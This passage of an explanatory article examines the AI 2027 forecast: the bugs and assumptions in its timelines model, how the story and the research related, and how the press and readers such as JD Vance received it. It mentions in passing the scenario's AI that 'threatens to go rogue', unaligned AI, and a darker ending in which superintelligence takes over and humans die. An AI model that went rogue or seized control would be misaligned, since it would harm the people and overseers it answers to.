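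The authors' main argument for expecting superexponential growth was that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If people can build such an AI with a finite amount of computing power and research, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. They also thought that planning and correcting mistakes matter more as tasks get longer, so an AI able to handle a one-year project already has most of the ability it needs for a two-year one. These arguments make superexponential growth plausible eventually, but they give much less reason to expect it by 2027. titotal considered them far too weak for how much the forecast depended on them.

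METR had only 11 data points, too few to settle the matter. titotal drew six curves that arguably fit them, depending on which points one trusted, and the curves predicted a superhuman coder anywhere from within a year to never. The AI 2027 team wrote that they liked this part of the critique and would have been happy to publish it themselves.

They had also not run their model backwards to see whether it matched the past. When titotal did, the model had AI progress in early 2025 going about 66% faster than in 2022, a much larger speedup than they believed AI tools had produced. The cause was a bug. The code was supposed to raise AI's effect on the speed of research gradually, from 1.1 times at the start to 8.5 times with a superhuman coder. Halfway there, it used √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.1 times. Lifland had meant to average only the part above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.9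 times. Fixing this one line made the median nine months later. It also made the superexponential curve fit the past much better, which they attributed largely to luck.

AI 2027's website also showed a graph with a curve rising steeply through METR's data. Alexander and Kokotajlo later posted versions with new AI models added, as modest evidence for their forecast. Neither of the two methods had produced that curve. Lifland had drawn it separately as an illustration, making each doubling 15% easier instead of 10%, and the authors later found a bug in its code too. They apologised and relabelled it. They also pointed out that the curve was higher in 2025 than their real model's, so using it had made the new results look less favourable to short timelines than they were. That seems right, and it makes deliberate deception unlikely, but people had still been checking AI's progress against a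 curve that wasn't the forecast.

After the authors corrected everything that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, and made a few smaller fixes, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder in the simpler model moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors paid each critic $500. They refused to call the model bad, and said they should have given superexponential growth more weight.

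They disagreed most about whether to publish a model like this at all. titotal accepted rough models but objected to people treating "shoddy toy models as rigorous research" and planning their lives around them. The authors answered that the alternative to a rough model is intuition alone. Lifland gave the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school. The degree makes less sense if AGI is likely to arrive before it pays off, so that person has to assume something about when AGI will come, even without putting a number on it. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal on the forum LessWrong, made a similar argument, praising titotal's technical work but finding titotal too confident about the philosophy.

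Lifland is right that nobody can avoid guessing. But when corrections to a model's code and method move its median by 27 months, the model doesn't make the guess much more precise. It can support the claim that 2027 was possible, and 30% is a high enough chance to take seriously, but it can't support a forecast of a particular month.

### Which research went into the story

The research for AI 2027 wasn't finished before the story was written. A reader would reasonably think it was, and that Alexander then turned it into prose, because Roose quoted Lifland saying: "We took what we thought would happen and tried to make it engaging". Alexander did take no credit for the forecast in *Introducing AI 2027*.

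This came out in the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a post about titotal's work. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and had a part in how AI 2027 presented itself, described the timelines supplement as a "sanity-check" on beliefs that the group already held. Another commenter had found that people outside AI research were "extremely surprised" to hear that the models hadn't generated the story. Kokotajlo objected that this went too far. After comparing memories with Lifland, he wrote that the group had worked on the scenario and the supplements in parallel for months, and that even Habryka's description undersold the research. His account differs a lot from one supplement to the next:

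| Supplement | What it contributed, according to Kokotajlo |
| --- | --- |
| Computing power | The group had a first version in early 2024 and put its numbers, and later revisions, straight into the scenario |
| AI goals | Early versions largely decided which goals the fictional AIs would have |
| Security | Partly a check and partly a source; it confirmed that the theft of a model was likely and shaped the cyberattacks |
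| Takeoff | Helped to choose the milestones and how much AI speeds up research at each; mostly a check on the pace |
| Timelines | The year came from Kokotajlo's own median at the start, which drew on general arguments and a crude early model; the finished model was a check |

Lifland gave AXRP much the same account in 2026. He explained that the group could revise the computing figures late in the process without affecting the plot, but moving the takeoff to 2028 or halving its speed would have meant rewriting most of the story.

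The timelines model was a useful check on the scenario only if its results could have counted against it. Kokotajlo said that the group would have rewritten the scenario if the model had made 2027 look implausible, and the model did help to push his own median back to 2028. But the model was flexible enough that it was never very likely to make 2027 look implausible. The supplement reports medians of 2027, 2028 and 2032 from three different sets of estimates.

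Few people had tested the timelines model before publication. A co-author of the supplement wrote in the same thread that the model had received about 5% as much effort as the scenario. The group sent it to everyone who reviewed the later drafts, but almost none of them seem to have looked at it. A few professional forecasters did, mainly to supply estimates, and nobody raised titotal's objections. The co-author was surprised that critics had since spent so much time on the timelines and so little on the scenario. Another commenter answered that the early date was the most striking claim in AI 2027, while people in the field had been discussing takeoffs at least as fast as the scenario's for years. That seems right, and it applies to Times readers too.

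Nobody has watched AI automate AI research, so no model of it can meet the standard that titotal is used to in physics, where physicists trust a model when it matches data or follows from a well-understood theory. AI 2027 didn't claim to meet that standard. Its website called the scenario a "best guess" and the task "impossible", and compared the exercise to the American military's war games about an invasion of Taiwan. Forecasters in this position can still show which of their numbers come from measurements and which from judgement, and change their answer when someone finds a mistake. The AI 2027 forecasters responded very well to mistakes that others found, but they separated measurement from judgement unevenly. They added a notice that the timelines forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" only after titotal's critique.

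Farhadi's criticism is therefore too sweeping if it means AI 2027 had no research behind it, because the computing figures and METR's measurements are ordinary evidence. But it is a fair criticism of the date. The year 2027 began as one experienced forecaster's opinion, and the graphs and code the group published with it made it look more like a measurement. Kokotajlo's forecasting record is therefore a large part of the case for believing the date.

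## What part did the article play in AI 2027's public reception?

The article was one piece of a planned launch. On 27 March 2025, a week before the website opened, a Times photographer took the picture of Kokotajlo and Lifland that appears with The Star's copy of the article, so the group had given the newspaper access before the launch. Alexander, who had volunteered for publicity as well as writing, announced the scenario on Astral Codex Ten, and he and Kokotajlo gave a three-hour interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, released at about the same time. Alexander's post, *Introducing AI 2027*, has the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", a warning that Times readers didn't get.

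Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that within a few weeks, almost a million people had visited the website and 166,000 had watched the Patel interview. Lifland later told AXRP that this was far more attention than he had expected, at about the 90th percentile of what he had thought possible. The group gave no figure for visitors who came from the Times, so the article's share is unknown. Even if everyone who watched the interview had gone on to the website, they would have made up only about a sixth of the visitors, though that ignores people who only listened.

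The authors also talked to the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the legal site Lawfare, and spoke at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI, which Kokotajlo had left. Their round-up of media attention lists the Times's podcast first among shows but omits Roose's article. They may have considered the article part of the launch rather than a reaction to it.

### Where the article turned up again

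The Star republished the article on 4 April with the word "Opinion" in front of the headline. The label is fair because Roose argues with the people he is writing about, although most of the column is reporting.

Roose's article gave Chinese readers part of the case against AI 2027 within a day of the launch. On 4 April, the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan published a long piece on AI 2027, which two mainstream sites, Sina Finance and The Paper, also carried. The piece ends with the sceptics, quoting Roose himself and Farhadi, who had made his criticism to Roose. It also repeats Kokotajlo's 70% estimate. Roose appears in the piece as a critic, although he had called this kind of forecasting worth doing.

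The Chinese piece took most of its material from AI 2027 itself. Its headline was about superintelligence taking over the world in 2027 and people becoming "NPCs", the background characters in a video game. Its timeline omitted every reference to China, even though Chinese spies appear in Roose's opening paragraph. It isn't clear whether the writer, an editor or an official removed them. On the question-and-answer site Zhihu, where a thread about AI 2027 drew about 155,000 views, people discussed the US-China rivalry openly, and many complained that the scenario was biased against China. The blogger se gyges, quoted in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, similarly complained in English that Chinese AI in the story is always unaligned.

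There is little evidence of the article's influence elsewhere. One sceptical blogger, who had talked to Dean after an event at Harvard, linked to the Times article as background but had read the scenario only because of Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions. Max Harms of MIRI, who published a detailed response on 9 April, had been telling lots of people to read AI 2027 and also recommended the Patel interview. People who already followed AI safety had little need for a newspaper summary. The article probably mattered more to other people, who are also less likely to blog about where they heard of AI 2027.

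### The Times returns to Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo was a guest on Hard Fork, the Times podcast that Roose hosts with Casey Newton of Platformer, on 11 April. In that episode, *Big Tech's Tariff Chaos + A.I. 2027 + Llama Drama* (2025), Roose said that while he was reporting on the scenario, one prominent AI researcher had thought it was an April Fool's joke, and some people hardly seemed to think it worth engaging with. Kokotajlo responded that they should "go write your own damn scenario then". He predicted that their scenarios would either be just as outlandish or assume that AI progress hits a wall.

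One of the hosts then read out an email from David Autor, an economist at MIT, about the jump from superhuman coding to AGI. Autor thought today's language models were a very powerful version of one part of human thinking, and that strengthening that part wouldn't supply the others. He didn't believe that "swimming faster and faster allows you to fly". Autor was giving a reason for the doubt about other skills that Roose had raised in his article. Kokotajlo agreed, and said that in the scenario AI researchers go through several changes of paradigm before they reach superintelligence. His reply answers only half of the objection, because the scenario also assumes that AIs that are good at coding will speed up the search for new paradigms enough to find them within months, and someone who shares Autor's doubts has no obvious reason to expect that.

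The hosts also brought up Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, who had argued that AI 2027 could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Kokotajlo said the group had worried about this from the first day. He recalled that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about AGI, with speeding up its arrival by getting others interested in it. But Kokotajlo preferred to tell everyone what he expected rather than keep quiet and hope that the right people ended up in the right positions. If Huang is right, an article in the Times makes the problem worse, because it reaches people who would never have found the website. But Huang's worry is about what readers will do, and a large audience alone doesn't show that anyone has started racing harder to build AGI.

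The podcast also covered several things the article left out, so its listeners would have understood the forecast much better than people who had only read the article. Kokotajlo put the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 at only 50%, and explained how uncertain the pace was after that. The hosts described both endings, and Kokotajlo said the group thought the darker one was most likely. He also told listeners where on the website to find the research behind the numbers.

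In May, the Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for another of the newspaper's podcasts. The transcript, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), ran under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". A few minutes into the interview, Kokotajlo said his guess was now "more like 2028 instead of 2027", and Douthat joked about the extra year of human civilisation.

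Douthat also gave a concrete example of the bottlenecks that Roose had mentioned only in general terms. If a superintelligence works out how to build a robot plumber, somebody still has to find land for the factory, get permission to build and set up the supply chains. Based on how long such things take now, Douthat guessed it would take five to ten years to get from the design to large numbers of factories. Kokotajlo called that reasonable but expected it to go substantially faster. In the scenario, governments create special economic zones without red tape, because they want the wealth and because a president who hears that China is moving faster will find it hard to say no. Kokotajlo's answer therefore depends more on what politicians would do than on what AI could do, and Douthat, who writes about politics, had good reason to be sceptical.

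Whatever attention Roose brought to AI 2027, he didn't commit the Times to its forecast. A day after the interview, the newspaper published "Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Anytime Soon". UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Radically unpredictable times* (2025) lists the two together as "radically contrastive articles".

### What JD Vance read

The most prominent known reader of AI 2027 is probably JD Vance, the American vice president. Douthat interviewed him in Rome for an episode published on 21 May, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, and mentioned that the show's previous guest had been "making prophecies of imminent AI-driven doom". Vance replied, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," but said he hadn't listened to the podcast.

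Vance didn't name Kokotajlo or AI 2027, but Kokotajlo had been on the show the week before, and no other paper is an obvious candidate. His remark is therefore good evidence that the scenario reached the White House, but he didn't say how he had come across it. Roose's article could have led him to it, as could an adviser or a friend in the technology industry.

AI 2027 doesn't seem to have persuaded Vance that the economy is about to change completely. He expected AI to make workers more productive, as he thought cash machines had done for bank tellers, and agreed with Douthat that this was a relatively slow pace of change. He was more worried about teenagers growing attached to chatbots and about the collapse of cybersecurity. His views came closest to AI 2027 when Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because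 China might carry on and leave Americans "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". The committee in the story faces much the same dilemma in October 2027. But fear of losing a race with China was common in Washington long before AI 2027, so Vance may have got it elsewhere.

### The end of the world in April 2027

As the story spread, the year 2027 spread with it. The Week used it in the headline *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?* In July 2025, Cityview, a local American paper, published *We will all be dead by 2030* (2025), whose full headline attributes this prediction to a "credentialed forecast". The year 2030 is correct for the scenario's darker ending, but the headline ignores the other one. Cityview probably did not get the date from Roose, since he wrote that the scenario ends in late 2027 and Cityview quotes the website's opening line. That same month, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder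 of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, described both endings in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), but he too summarised the scenario as predicting superhuman AI by 2027.

People who read AI 2027 itself also focused on the date. The group had offered to bet with sceptics, and within weeks Kokotajlo and colleagues complained that most of the proposed bets came down to whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. The first two bets they confirmed included one of this kind, in which Diego Basch staked $100 that no AI would reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. In the other, Jan Kulveit bet, at odds of eight to one, that AI 2027 would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 post.

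The worst confusion came in January 2026, after the group released a new forecasting model with later dates. Inc's article, reposted on a blog as *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), stated that Kokotajlo "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". Even in the scenario's darker ending, that happens about three years later. The month may have come from the scenario's publication date, April 2025. Inc then reported that Kokotajlo was going back on his prediction and now expected superintelligence in 2034.

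The AI Futures Project published a correction that also covered reports in The Guardian, The Independent, the Daily Mirror and The Washington Post. It found three kinds of mistake:

| Mistake | Where the group found it |
| --- | --- |
| Implying that the authors had been confident of 2027 | The Guardian, Inc, Daily Mirror |
| Comparing the old most likely year with the new model's result at its median settings | The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post, Daily Mirror |
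| Treating Lifland's settings, which the model's website showed by default, as Kokotajlo's view | The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post, Daily Mirror |

The second and third mistakes both made the change look bigger. The comparison started from 2027, earlier than either man's median, and ended with a date based on the settings of Lifland, who expected AGI later than Kokotajlo did. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by less than three years, from 2028 to December 2030, but comparing 2027 with 2034, as Inc did, made the delay look like seven years.

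The group took some of the blame, admitting that it hadn't shown its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. It also changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings by default. Lifland told AXRP that a note beside the graphs had said the numbers were his own, but journalists attributed them to Kokotajlo anyway, probably because Kokotajlo is better known. Roose had made a milder version of this mistake in April 2025, when he presented Kokotajlo's date as the whole group's.

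At most, the article reinforced a misunderstanding that the scenario's title had already encouraged. It gave the end of 2027 but not the later medians, and it stopped the story at the point where an AI "threatens to go rogue", so a reader could well have concluded that disaster was due that year. But the January reports can be explained without the article. The year is in the scenario's title, Kokotajlo was the scenario's public face, and a hurried visitor to the new model's website would have seen the wrong person's numbers. Lifland himself thought the name had contributed to people focusing on timelines "more than we anticipated".

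Lifland didn't entirely regret the attention to dates, because he thought many people had rightly concluded that AGI could come soon. He was more disappointed that, although plenty of people had read the scenario, little good work had built on it. Roose thought people would need to imagine strange futures of this kind, but by Lifland's account, the alternative scenarios that some people sent in were less exciting than the group had hoped.

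### AI 2040

The group published its next scenario, *AI 2040*, on 9 July 2026. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe it as "a recommendation, *not* a prediction". In the story, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A year earlier, Kokotajlo had needed to tell Douthat that AI 2027 was a forecast and that the group wasn't recommending any of it.

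An early commenter on the announcement doubted the plan's politics. He read it as assuming that by 2028 American leaders would see AI much as the AI safety community does, as a race to superintelligence inseparable from relations with China. If they did, he thought they would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to leave them in private hands.

In August, AXRP introduced its episode on AI 2027 by telling listeners that it covered the older scenario, not AI 2040, "the newest coolest thing" from the group. The new title also contains a year, and anyone who takes it as the group's revised forecast for superintelligence will be ten years too late, because the story itself gives 2030 if governments do nothing.
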